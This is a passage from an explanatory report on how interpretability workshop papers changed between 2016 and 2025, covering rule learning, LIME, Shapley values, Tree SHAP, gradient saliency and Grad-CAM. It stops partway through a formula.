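# How the methods and models studied in interpretability workshop papers changed, 2016–2025

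## Interpretability workshops and how their papers can be sorted

Interpretability researchers try to explain how machine-learning models reach their outputs. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set by training on data. Some models have only a dozen parameters, which anyone can read, but large language models have billions, and even the engineers who train them cannot tell what a given parameter contributes by looking at it.

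The reasons for wanting an explanation have varied. In 2017 the organisers of the *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), wrote about doctors choosing treatments and judges setting prison sentences using predictions they could not inspect. In 2024 the organisers of ICML's Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop worried that people were deploying ever larger models while knowing little about how they worked.

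A 2016 workshop paper might offer a short set of rules for detecting Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, while a 2024 paper might analyze the internal layers of a language model. The workshops' lists of papers can partly show how far researchers moved from readable rules to the internals of language models, and why.

### What a workshop is

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences. The large conferences set aside a day or two for workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single theme with their own organisers. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS until 2018, NeurIPS since) hosts dozens each year. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, describes a one-day event of seven to nine hours, meant for informal discussion of work in progress. A typical programme includes invited talks, a panel and poster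 sessions, where authors answer questions beside a printed summary of their work.

Selection happens at two levels. First, the conference picks the workshops. In 2024, 204 teams applied to NeurIPS and 56 succeeded, a little over a quarter (Salim, Han and colleagues, 2024, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops*). Under the 2026 guidance, a team has three pages to make its case and must explain why the workshop should happen now. Fresh topics gain credit, so a new theme probably has an edge, although belonging to an existing series neither helps nor hurts.

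The organisers then pick the papers, and the bar is much lower. In *Your NeurIPS Workshop was Accepted*, a 2023 guide for organisers, McAllister and Gal put the usual acceptance rate at 50–90% of submissions. Reviewing is optional, but where it happens they suggest three reviewers per paper. Two favourable ratings probably mean acceptance, and even one means the organisers should read the reviews closely. They also advise organisers to consider accepting a paper rejected only for weak experiments if its idea is new and on topic. The ICML 2024 workshop fits this range, having accepted 93 of more than 140 submissions, or at most two in three. Selection can also be quick. The organisers of the 2017 NIPS symposium closed submissions on 20 October and answered authors on 23 October.

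Most workshops are non-archival, so acceptance does not count as formal publication and authors can later submit a fuller version to a conference or journal. This helps explain why the papers are short. McAllister and Gal recommend allowing four-page submissions because some computer-vision conferences treat a longer peer-reviewed workshop paper as already published. The ICML 2024 workshop took papers of four or eight pages, and its 2025 successor took papers of four or nine.

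### What the lists are good for, and where they mislead

This looseness helps anyone tracking a field. Papers are presented soon after they are submitted. For the ICML 2024 workshop, authors submitted papers by 29 May and presented them on 27 July. Organisers reject relatively few papers, so the accepted list stays fairly close to what people were working on at the time. Important work sometimes appears at a workshop before it reaches the main conference. The *Best paper award talks* (2016) at that year's NIPS workshop included one by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee on an unexpected unity among methods for explaining predictions. A year later they published the developed version, SHAP, at the main conference, and it became one of the most widely used ways to score input features.

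Acceptance at a workshop is weak evidence that a result holds up, and paper counts measure attention rather than success. Workshop papers are not always early reports. NeurIPS tells workshops to exclude work that has already appeared at a machine-learning conference, but ICML's practice has been looser. The organisers of the *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* invited work at any stage, including papers already accepted by the main conference.

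Authors also respond to what organisers ask for. The 2017 WHI call listed rule learning, symbolic regression (searching for a short formula that fits the data) and generalized additive models, which add up one curve per input feature. The 2024 organisers wrote that they were "particularly excited" about work building on dictionary learning, including sparse autoencoders. Part of the difference between the two lists therefore existed before anyone submitted a paper.

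Rival venues are a further complication, especially for work on images. In 2016, an author with a new visualisation of what an image network had learned could submit it to ICML's *2016 Workshop on Visualization for Deep Learning* instead of WHI. In 2017, NIPS hosted *Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* in addition to its interpretability symposium. In 2025, Rott Shaham, Gandelsman and colleagues organised *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* at the computer-vision conference CVPR. If a later list has few image papers, some may have gone to other venues.

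The date a workshop was founded is a poor guide to when its line of research began. In the announcement *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, an organiser called the workshop a "lagging indicator" of the field's academic standing. Researchers had been working on mechanistic interpretability for years by then, much of it outside academic conferences.

### The workshops and their dates

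The table lists the events whose papers are counted in later sections. Dates for the early events come from the *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016), NeurIPS's *NIPS 2016 Workshop Book* (2016) and Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues' symposium proceedings, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). BlackboxNLP, a series on neural networks for language, began at the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), according to the front matter of *The 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP* (2018). The series' most recent volume in the period is *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop*, edited by Belinkov, Mueller and colleagues (2025).

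| Event | Date and place | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop on Human Interpretability (WHI), ICML | 23 June 2016, New York; again in 2017 | Models that people can understand, and ways to interpret black boxes |
| Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems, NIPS workshop | 9 December 2016, Barcelona | Structure and predictions of complex models, from rules to deep learning |
| Interpretable Machine Learning, NIPS symposium | 7 December 2017, Long Beach | Broad: explanation, causality, safety, scientific discovery |
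| BlackboxNLP | Yearly editions from 1 November 2018 (Brussels) to November 2025 (Suzhou) | Neural networks that process language |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, ICML | 27 July 2024, Vienna | Reverse engineering the internal computations of neural networks |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, NeurIPS | 7 December 2025, San Diego | Using internal states of neural networks to understand them |

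Unlike the other workshops, BlackboxNLP has formal proceedings, published by the Association for Computational Linguistics, so its record is stable. It is also the only long series here with one name and one broad purpose, so changes in what organisers ask for are less likely to affect the counts. Because it covers only language, it can show researchers moving from one kind of language model to another, but not from tables or images to language.

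Attendance doesn't help date the change. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), who organised the first BlackboxNLP, report in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* that more than 600 people signed up. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for a third edition, that the NeurIPS 2025 workshop also drew over 600.

### Models, layers and activations

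A few technical terms recur in almost every paper on these lists. Tabular data are arranged in rows and columns, such as one row per patient and one column per measurement. Models for such data can be as simple as a short set of rules or a decision tree, which sorts cases by a sequence of yes-or-no questions.

A neural network is harder to read. It passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer uses the network's parameters to combine the numbers it receives, then passes the results to the next layer. The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are its activations. Parameters stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input. An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a score for each possible label, such as "cat" or "truck".

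The gradient measures how sensitive an output y is to one input number xᵢ. It is the rate ∂y/∂xᵢ at which y changes when xᵢ changes very slightly and everything else stays the same. If y is the score for "cat" and xᵢ is the brightness of one pixel, a large positive gradient means that brightening the pixel a little would raise the score. Many explanation methods use gradients with respect to inputs, while training uses gradients with respect to parameters.

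A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text, usually to the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Until the late 2010s, many language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and update a state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. The state after token t is hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the new token and f is the same learned function at every step.

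The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, has no such running state. In its attention layers, each position in the text draws information directly from other positions, in proportions that the network computes for each input. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head can draw on different positions. Alishahi and colleagues still treated the design as a novelty in their report on the 2018 workshop, and said little was known about why it performed so well. The familiar chatbots are now all transformer language models.

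### Sorting papers by method and by model

Each paper receives two labels, one for its main method and one for the main type of model it studies. It counts once on each axis, however many methods or models it uses. The method families are these:

| Method family | What the researchers mainly do |
|---|---|
| Interpretable by design | Build a model simple enough to read directly |
| Input attribution or surrogate | Score each part of an input by its influence on the output, or fit a simple model that imitates a complex one |
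| Concept attribution | Score how much a human-named concept, such as stripes, influences the output |
| Probing | Train a small classifier on activations to see what information they carry |
| Intervention on internals or circuit analysis | Change activations or components and measure the effect, or find the subset of components (the circuit) behind a behaviour |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Train a second network to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set |
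| Other | User studies, position papers, visualisation |

There are five model types: tabular, rule or tree models; image networks; recurrent networks; transformer language models; and a category for other models or none. Model type is recorded separately from method because the same family of methods was not always paired with the same type of model. For example, "MinimalRNN", on the 2017 symposium list, proposes a simpler recurrent network. It counts as interpretable by design, the family usually associated with rules and trees, although its model is a neural network.

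Two papers from opposite ends of the period show how the labels work. *Interpretable Two-Level Boolean Rule Learning for Classification* (Su, Wei and colleagues, 2016), presented at WHI, describes a method that learns rules from tables of yes-or-no features, balancing errors against the number of features a rule uses. One of its rules predicts Parkinson's disease from measurements of a person's voice. The rule returns "yes" if the fractal scaling exponent is above −6.7, or if all four of these hold: the voice's highest fundamental frequency is below 236.4 Hz, its lowest is below 181.0 Hz, and two other measurements are each below a fixed threshold. A reader can apply the whole model by hand and see which condition decided the answer, so it is easy to label the method "interpretable by design" and the model "tabular, rule or tree model".

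The 2024 example is harder to sort. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) studies several transformers, including OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma-2B. People can't read these models directly, so the researchers trained a second kind of model, sparse autoencoders, to make the activations from the attention layers legible. They then used the results to inspect all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% of the heads do several unrelated jobs. The paper's model type is clearly transformer language model.

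The paper by Kissane and colleagues fits two method families. They use sparse autoencoders to study a known circuit that predicts which name should come next in a sentence, and that analysis alone would belong under intervention and circuits. But the paper counts under SAE because its title and the main claim of its abstract are about sparse autoencoders, and it uses the circuit to demonstrate what they can do. The same test applies to other papers that fit two families.

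Kush Varshney, a co-author of the rule paper, posted the WHI 2016 proceedings online, and Neel Nanda, a co-author of the SAE paper, was on the organising committee in 2024. Organisers' interests can therefore shape a workshop's list of papers through their own submissions as well as through the call for papers. NeurIPS has since barred organisers from submitting to the NeurIPS workshops they run, under its 2026 guidance.

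### Limits of the counts

The counts in later sections were made for this report from titles and abstracts. Another reader would probably sort some borderline papers differently. Such differences matter more in short lists, so small differences between the early lists deserve little weight. Moving one paper shifts a family's share by four percentage points in the 2017 symposium proceedings, which hold 25 papers, but by about one point at the ICML 2024 workshop, which had 93.

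Some lists are also incomplete. An accepted list contains every paper a workshop accepted, but the published proceedings may contain only some of them. Authors at the 2017 symposium could choose whether to include their papers in the proceedings. The *call for papers* for a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on interventions in models let authors opt out of making their accepted work public. BlackboxNLP sorts its *Accepted Papers* for 2025 by submission type and lists 28 full papers, so counting only those would leave out the rest of the programme.

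Counting each paper once also has a drawback, because it omits secondary methods. The circuit column, for example, excludes the circuit analysis by Kissane and colleagues. When researchers routinely combine techniques, as many did by 2024, a family's share covers only the papers built mainly around its methods and understates how many used them.

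## Rules, trees and tabular data at the ICML workshops of 2016 and 2017

Half of the 24 papers on the 2016 WHI list deal with rules, trees or tables of features. Only one has a title about which parts of an image a model uses, though accounts of modern interpretability research often open with saliency maps, the heat maps that mark which pixels influenced an image classifier's output.

The table counts papers in the published proceedings. The 2016 counts come from the *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*, and the 2017 counts come from the shorter list in ICML (2017).

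| | WHI 2016 | WHI 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| **Method family** | | |
| Interpretable by design | 11 of 24 | 3 of 9 |
| Input attribution or surrogate | 5 of 24 | 3 of 9 |
| Concept attribution, probing, intervention on internals, SAE | 0 of 24 | 0 of 9 |
| Other | 8 of 24 | 3 of 9 |
| **Model type** | | |
| Tabular, rule or tree model | 12 of 24 | 3 of 9 |
| Image network | 1 of 24 | 0 of 9 |
| Recurrent network | 1 of 24 | 0 of 9 |
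| Transformer language model | 0 of 24 | 0 of 9 |
| Other or none | 10 of 24 | 6 of 9 |

Twelve of the 2016 papers and eight of the 2017 papers were labelled mainly from their titles, so a few labels may be wrong. For example, "Interpretable Active Learning" (2017) is counted under attribution but could belong under interpretable by design. The 2017 list is too short to support any trend. The lead of interpretable by design in 2016 is more certain, because it would still be the largest category without its two most doubtful papers.

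Six of the 2016 papers build or simplify rules and trees, including one on rules of musical composition. At least three concern text, through topics, hand-built word features or coloured highlighting. The papers use images as data more often than they study image networks. For example, *Clustering with a Reject Option* (Srivastava, Zou and colleagues, 2016) groups 10,000 small photographs using a mixture of Gaussian distributions, and studies how an analyst can reject one grouping and ask for another.

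The exception is *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016), which compares the image regions people use to answer a question with those that neural networks weight most heavily. Participants saw a blurred image and a question about it, such as which game the players were playing, and sharpened the parts they needed. The best network's maps had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the human maps, while people's maps correlated at 0.62 with each other. A general predictor of where people look in any picture reached 0.50 with the human maps, mostly because both favour the centre. The paper counts under "other" because it studies human behaviour.

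A history of these workshops has to begin with models that people could read. Saliency maps were not necessarily rare in 2016, though, because researchers with image work could also go to ICML's visualisation workshop.

### Learning a short rule

Wei and colleagues, who learned the Parkinson's rule described earlier, worked with two-level rules. These either join several AND-clauses with OR, as the Parkinson's rule does, or join several OR-clauses with AND. The method is easier to explain with the second form. It first converts a measurement such as voice frequency into a set of yes-or-no questions about whether it exceeds a threshold.

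Learning the rule means choosing which features go into which clause. Wei and colleagues chose them to minimise

total cost = Σᵢ (changes needed to get example i right) + θ × (number of features in the rule).

The parameter θ sets the penalty on a rule's length, so a larger θ leads to shorter rules, even if they make more errors.

The first term counts the changes to the rule needed to get each example right, which is a finer measure than the number of mistakes. Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if feature j is true of example i, and let wⱼᵣ be 1 if clause r contains feature j. If the right answer for example i is "yes", every OR-clause has to hold, so each clause with no true feature needs one change, for a total of Σᵣ max(0, 1 − Σⱼ aᵢⱼwⱼᵣ). If the right answer is "no", only one clause has to fail. The count is then the number of true features in the clause with the fewest, minᵣ Σⱼ aᵢⱼwⱼᵣ, because deleting those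 features makes that clause fail.

For example, the invented rule "(fever or cough) and (smoker or over 60)" wrongly returns "yes" for a healthy 40-year-old smoker with a fever and a cough. Making the first clause fail would require deleting two conditions, but the second requires deleting only one, so this patient adds 1 to the penalty. In a longer version of the paper, Wei and colleagues also tried adding the number of errors to the number of features, and found that the finer measure generally worked better.

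Checking every possible rule would take too long, so Wei and colleagues temporarily let each wⱼᵣ take fractional values. This turns the choice of a single clause into a linear program, a standard problem that software solves quickly. One of their two algorithms improves one clause at a time while holding the others fixed.

They tested the method on ten datasets against established rule and tree learners, including C5.0 and RIPPER. Each cell below gives the test error and the average number of features in the learned rules.

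| Dataset | Wei and colleagues, one clause at a time | C5.0 | RIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (telescope signals) | 17.4%; 11.4 features | 14.1%; 366.7 features | 15.1%; 110.0 features |
| Parkinson's (voice) | 12.8%; 8.2 features | 16.4%; 16.6 features | 10.7%; 6.0 features |
| ILPD (liver patients) | 28.6%; 0 features | 30.5%; 45.5 features | 31.9%; 7.0 features |

On the telescope data, C5.0 was 3.3 percentage points more accurate than the new method, but it used over 30 times as many features, too many for a person to keep in mind. On the Parkinson's data, RIPPER was more accurate than the new method and used fewer features. On the liver data, a rule with no features, which gives every patient the same answer, made fewer errors than the longer rules. Its brevity reflects the data more than the quality of the rule. C5.0 and RIPPER ranked slightly ahead on accuracy when averaged over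 all ten datasets, so the case for the new method is that its rules are shorter and only modestly less accurate.

### LIME: a simple model around one input

At the same workshop, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* that using only readable models gave up too much. They proposed training whatever model works best and explaining it afterwards from its inputs and outputs alone. Their main example was judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, which a short set of rules is unlikely to do well because the vocabulary is so large and words such as "not" change a sentence's meaning so much. Treating the model as a black box also lets a company replace it without retraining users to read a new kind of explanation.

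In *A Model Explanation System*, Turner (2016) took the same position on detecting credit card fraud. He was unwilling to give up any accuracy, and generated a short condition to go with each alert, such as two in-person purchases in the United States followed by $1,700 spent in another country.

The method that Ribeiro and colleagues presented is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It explains one prediction at a time by fitting a surrogate that imitates the complex model only near a single input:

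1. Describe the input in terms a person understands. For a sentence this is a list of which words are present, even if the model itself uses long vectors of numbers. For an image it is a list of patches.
2. Make many altered copies, for instance by deleting some of the words.
3. Run the black-box model on every copy and record its outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original.
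5. Fit a simple model to those outputs, so that errors on the close copies count most.

LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, Πₓ) + Ω(g). Here f is the black box, Πₓ weights points by their closeness to the input x, L measures how badly g imitates f under that weighting, and Ω penalises complexity. According to *MeLIME* (2020), a paper on a later variant, the original software used a linear model with at most K features and a weighted squared error, Σ Πₓ(z)(f(z) − g(z))², summed over the altered copies z. The weights came from a Gaussian curve, which falls smoothly with distance. The user sees the K words and their weights in a bar chart.

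Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on the sentence "This is not bad." with two classifiers, a simple one based on single words and a recurrent network. For the recurrent network, LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad". The weight on "bad" was positive because the network's positive prediction depended on the two words together, and a linear surrogate can show a combination only by giving weight to each word.

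Some invented numbers show why, and how much the weighting matters. Suppose the network's positivity score is 0.9 for the full sentence, 0.1 without "not", 0.3 without "bad" and 0.5 without either. If all four versions count equally, the best linear fit gives "not" a weight of 0.3 and "bad" 0.1. If "near" is instead defined so narrowly that the version missing both words counts for nothing, the weights become 0.8 and 0.6, even though the network hasn't changed.

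Ribeiro and colleagues reported that people without machine-learning training could use LIME's explanations to pick which of two classifiers would do better on new data. They conceded that a black box may be unacceptable where the law requires an exact explanation, and that there is little reason to prefer a complex model if a few carefully built features make a simple one just as accurate. They also acknowledged that explanations of different inputs can contradict each other, since a flexible model may use the same feature in different ways. Later that year, in *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) turned to if-then rules, partly because a reader of a linear explanation cannot tell which other inputs it covers. LIME's random sampling also makes its explanations vary from one run to the next, a problem that later critics took up.

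### Shapley values: sharing out a prediction

In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) set out to fix the arbitrary weighting in LIME, among other things. They used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a team's winnings among its members. Here, the team members are the features and the winnings are the prediction.

A model with two features, A and B, might output 10 when neither is known, 30 when only A is known, 20 when only B is known and 60 when both are. The increase of 50 from 10 to 60 has to be divided between the two features. If A becomes known first, it adds 20 and B then adds 30. If B becomes known first, it adds 10 and A then adds 40. Averaging over the two orders gives A (20 + 40)/2 = 30 and B (30 + 10)/2 = 20, which add up to 50.

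With M features there are M! possible orders. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and f(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is what feature i adds to S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In the example, S can be empty or can hold the other feature, and each case has a weight of ½.

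Lundberg and Lee defend this formula as the only one that satisfies three modest requirements. The scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Two features that always contribute equally must get equal scores. If a feature adds at least as much in one model as in another, whatever else is known, its score in the first must be at least as high. The economist H. Peyton Young had proved in 1985 that only Shapley values meet all three. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME with a linear surrogate produces exactly these values if it weights the copies in one particular way. For "This is not bad." with the invented scores above, those weights give 0.3 and 0.1. In one of their tests, on a decision tree with ten features, LIME's usual weights reversed the direction of some effects.

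The proof gives a single answer only after someone has decided what the model's output is when a feature is "unknown", and averaging over the possible values is one choice among several. Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the SHAP paper, placed six existing methods within one framework.

The explanations could still be useful. Lundberg and Lee explained a 2,000-tree model that used census records to predict whether a person earned over $50,000 a year. They found that marital status was the strongest predictor and suggested that many people had reported a joint income.

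### A fault in older tree scores

By 2017 many analysts used ensembles of trees, which add up the outputs of hundreds or thousands of decision trees. Popular software already scored each feature's importance. At WHI 2017, *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that these scores could fall when a model relied more on a feature.

Their demonstration used two small trees and two symptoms, fever and cough, with all four combinations of symptoms equally common. The first tree asks about fever, then cough, and returns 80 if the patient has both and 0 otherwise. The second asks about cough first and returns the same values, plus 10 if the patient has a cough, so cough matters more in the second tree than in the first.

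The older score for a single prediction is calculated along the patient's path through the tree. Each feature is credited with the change in the average output after the question about it. For a patient with both fever and cough, the average in the first tree starts at 20, rises to 40 after the fever question and reaches 80 after the cough question, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. In the second tree, it starts at 25, rises to 50 after the cough question and reaches 90 after the fever question, so cough gets 25 and fever gets 40.

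| Scores for a patient with both symptoms | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cough, older score | 40 | 25 |
| Fever, older score | 20 | 40 |
| Cough, Shapley value | 30 | 35 |
| Fever, Shapley value | 30 | 30 |

Cough's score under the older method falls from 40 to 25 because the cough question moved to the top of the tree. That method in effect uses only one order of the features, the one the tree follows. Cough's Shapley value, which averages over both orders, rises from 30 to 35. Lundberg and Lee found the same fault in the "gain" score, which measures how much error each question removes and is the default for whole datasets in XGBoost, scikit-learn and R's gbm package. Anyone who had used these scores to compare features had reason to recheck the results.

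Shapley values were slow to compute because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. Lundberg and Lee's algorithm, Tree SHAP, moves down each tree once and tracks what proportion of all the sets would reach each leaf, the end point of a branch, so it doesn't have to list them. This cuts the running time from the order of T·L·2ᴹ to T·L·D², where T is the number of trees, L the most leaves in any tree, M the number of features and D the greatest depth. Explaining a prediction from a model with thousands of trees and hundreds of inputs then takes a fraction of a second.

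Lundberg and Lee also tried the scores on data from 518 participants in an Alzheimer's study. An ensemble of 300 trees predicted each person's cognitive score from 200 gene-activity features, and they grouped people whose predictions had similar explanations. Groups based on Shapley values accounted for more of the variation in cognitive scores than groups based on the older method. Grouping people directly by their gene data did no better than chance, but that comparison is less informative because only the explanations drew on a model trained to predict cognitive scores. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) added a user study and reported that the new scores agreed better with human intuition.

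### Who was meant to read the explanations

The application papers of 2016 name their intended readers, few of whom were machine-learning researchers. Souillard-Mandar, Davis and colleagues (2016) wrote *Interpretable Machine Learning Models for the Digital Clock Drawing Test* for clinicians who screen patients for dementia and similar conditions. In the test, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, then copies a printed one, while a digital pen records each stroke. Clinicians told the researchers they could accept roughly a sheet as short as those already in use, with simple arithmetic and features they could check by eye.

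The resulting sheet for memory impairment has nine items, and a total below 10 counts as a warning. Two drawings without errors score 15 points: 5 for having all the digits in order, 5 for the hour hand, 1 for well-placed digits on the first clock, and 4 for well-placed digits on the second. A patient who is misled by the words "ten past" and points the minute hand at the 10 loses 6 points. That mistake alone lowers the total to 9, which counts as a warning.

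Souillard-Mandar and colleagues also measured how much accuracy this simplicity sacrificed, using the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient as more impaired than a random healthy person, where 0.5 is guessing. For memory impairment, the best existing clinical scoring system reached 0.73 and the nine-item sheet 0.78. A point-scoring model that could draw on every feature reached 0.83, and the best unrestricted model, using every feature, reached 0.93. Both sides of the argument over black boxes could cite this result, since the readable models beat current clinical practice but fell well short of the best unrestricted model.

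Gallego-Ortiz and Martel (2016) designed the system in *Interpreting extracted rules from ensemble of trees* for radiologists. They trained a tree ensemble on 627 breast lesions seen in MRI scans, 245 of them cancerous, then kept a small set of its rules. The prediction for a new lesion is a weighted average of the rules it meets. A graph shows the most heavily weighted of these rules, with thresholds translated into words such as "low" or "very high". The system's AUC was 0.84. They illustrated it with two cases but reported no trial of radiologists using it.

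*ACDC* (Park, Ho and Ghosh, 2016) proposes a method to help hospital staff decide which patients need scarce resources. It replaces a branching tree with a single chain of questions. Each question sets aside a mostly low-risk group, so those who remain are at higher risk. A nurse could follow the chain from the top and stop at the first question that set the patient aside. In intensive-care records of 3,590 patients, 361 of whom had a cardiac arrest, four questions about blood pressure and blood oxygen isolated a group with 5.8 times the baseline risk.

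Outside medicine, *Building an Interpretable Recommender via Loss-Preserving Transformation* (Dhurandhar, Oh and Petrik, 2016) was written for marketing managers who distrusted recommendations they could not check or adjust. A typical rule would show one version of a promotion to customers under 30 who spend more than $500 a month. *Explaining Classification Models Built on High-Dimensional Sparse Data* (Moeyersoms, d'Alessandro and colleagues, 2016) dealt with records of behaviour, which can have millions of features. A large coefficient means little if hardly anyone has the feature, so its rankings of features also took account of how often each was present.

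*Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals* (Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues, 2016) studies models that infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation from Facebook Likes, with explanations meant for the users themselves. For each user whose score for a trait fell in the top tenth, Chen and colleagues removed Likes one at a time, most influential first, until the score dropped out of that range. The removed Likes explain the inference and are the ones the user would hide to prevent it. Across 23 traits, users had to hide an average of about seven of their hundreds of Likes. With naive Bayes, another standard model, the average rose to about 50, so a company could make hiding much harder by changing its model.

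## Saliency maps and concepts for image classifiers, 2016–2020

Almost no papers on the WHI lists of 2016 and 2017 studied image networks, but about a third of those at the NIPS symposium of December 2017 did. Over the same period, the share of papers on models built to be read directly fell. The table sorts three more lists by the same rules as before.

| | NIPS workshop 2016 | NIPS symposium 2017 | WHI 2018 |
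|---|---|---|---|
| **Method family** | | | |
| Interpretable by design | 12 of 31 | 7 of 25 | 2 of 17 |
| Input attribution or surrogate | 10 of 31 | 6 of 25 | 8 of 17 |
| Concept attribution | 0 of 31 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 17 |
| Probing | 1 of 31 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 17 |
| Intervention on internals, SAE | 0 of 31 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 17 |
| Other | 8 of 31 | 12 of 25 | 7 of 17 |
| **Model type** | | | |
| Tabular, rule or tree model | 8 of 31 | 8 of 25 | 3 of 17 |
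| Image network | 2 of 31 | 9 of 25 | 5 of 17 |
| Recurrent network | 2 of 31 | 1 of 25 | 1 of 17 |
| Transformer language model | 0 of 31 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 17 |
| Other or none | 19 of 31 | 7 of 25 | 8 of 17 |

The 2016 column comes from a blog post, *#NIPS2016* (2016), which reprints 31 abstracts without their titles. The labels in the other two columns are based mainly on the titles in *Interpretable Machine Learning* and in the *Proceedings of the 2018 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2018), so a handful may be wrong. For example, "Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression" (2017) counts as "other", but another reader might call compression an intervention because it removes parts of the network.

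The counts stop in 2018 because no paper list was available for WHI 2020. The organisers promised online proceedings in their call for papers, *ICML 2020 Workshop* (2020), but ICML's page for the event gives only their names and a short description. The call still invited work on rule learning and generalized additive models, alongside the interpretation of deep networks, so the organisers at least were still interested in readable models.

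The share of papers on image networks peaked at 36% in 2017. The 2016 share is low partly because strict labelling excluded several abstracts that discuss neural networks in general. Adding the four that most plausibly involve images would bring the count to 6 of 31 (19%), still well below the 2017 share. Rival workshops probably drew image papers away in both years. *List of reference papers*, a page from ICML's visualisation workshop, mentions one at the Asian computer-vision conference in 2016.

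Interpretable-by-design papers fell from 39% of the NIPS 2016 list to 28% in 2017 and 12% at WHI 2018. Differences between the organisers may have contributed, since those of the NIPS 2016 workshop, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems*, had asked for methods that reveal structure in data, which favours readable models. But the share also fell within WHI, from 11 of 24 papers in 2016 to 2 of 17 in 2018, which is harder to attribute to a change of organisers. The two papers in 2018 were "Deep Neural Decision Trees" and one on learning several sets of rules for the same task. The lists are short, but the direction is fairly clear.

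Readable models were also becoming more varied. One NIPS 2016 paper presented a learned list of if-then rules for treating asthma that weighs a treatment's benefit against its cost. Another attached a hidden Markov model, a simpler statistical model of sequences, to a recurrent network so that people could follow part of what the network did. But according to NeurIPS, both of that year's best-paper awards went to papers on measuring feature importance. One was Lundberg and Lee's paper, and the other proposed a score that can detect features that matter only in combination.

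The only probing paper tested whether the vectors that various models produce for a tweet encoded its length, hashtags or capitalisation, by training separate classifiers on those vectors. Language researchers soon had their own workshop for this kind of work.

### Gradient saliency

The simplest saliency map shows the gradient of one label's score with respect to every pixel. Software can compute all of these gradients in one backward pass through the network, then colour each pixel by the size of its gradient. The method needs no retraining and no altered copies of the image, so it takes much less computation than LIME.

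A gradient describes only very small changes, however, and this can mislead. Suppose a score rises with a pixel's brightness x until x = 1 and then stays flat, so that y = min(x, 1). At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the score would fall from 1 to 0 if the pixel went black. Integrated Gradients, a method from 2017, deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a reference image, usually a black one, to the real image. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the two, so that pixel i gets the score

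eᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) × (average of ∂y/∂xᵢ along the path from x⁰ to x).

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives a score of 1, which is how much the pixel raised the output.

Guided Backpropagation, another popular variant, changes the backward pass. Many networks contain ReLU units, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Guided Backpropagation also blocks negative gradients at these units. The resulting pictures are sharp and show fur, eyes and outlines. Later tests found that they can look convincing for reasons that have little to do with the network.

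### Grad-CAM

Sharp pixel maps do not separate the evidence for one label from the evidence for another. *Grad-CAM* (2016), presented at the NIPS 2016 workshop, illustrated this with a photograph of a dog and a cat. Guided Backpropagation produced indistinguishable maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat", each highlighting both animals. Selvaraju, Das and colleagues wanted a map that would show where the evidence for one label lay.

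Their method works on convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time. Such a network slides many small pattern detectors over the picture. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid of activations that are high wherever its pattern appears. In the last convolutional layers the patterns tend to be meaningful, such as a face or a paw, and the grid still keeps track of roughly where they are. Grad-CAM uses these maps as follows:

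1. Run the image through the network and pick a label c, with score yᶜ.
2. Compute the gradient of yᶜ with respect to every activation in every feature map of the chosen layer.
3. Average the gradients over each map. The average is that map's weight, αₖᶜ.
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together.
5. Set all negative values to zero, and stretch the result over the original image as a heat map.

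In symbols, with Aᵏᵢⱼ for the activation in row i and column j of map k, and Z for the number of cells in a map:

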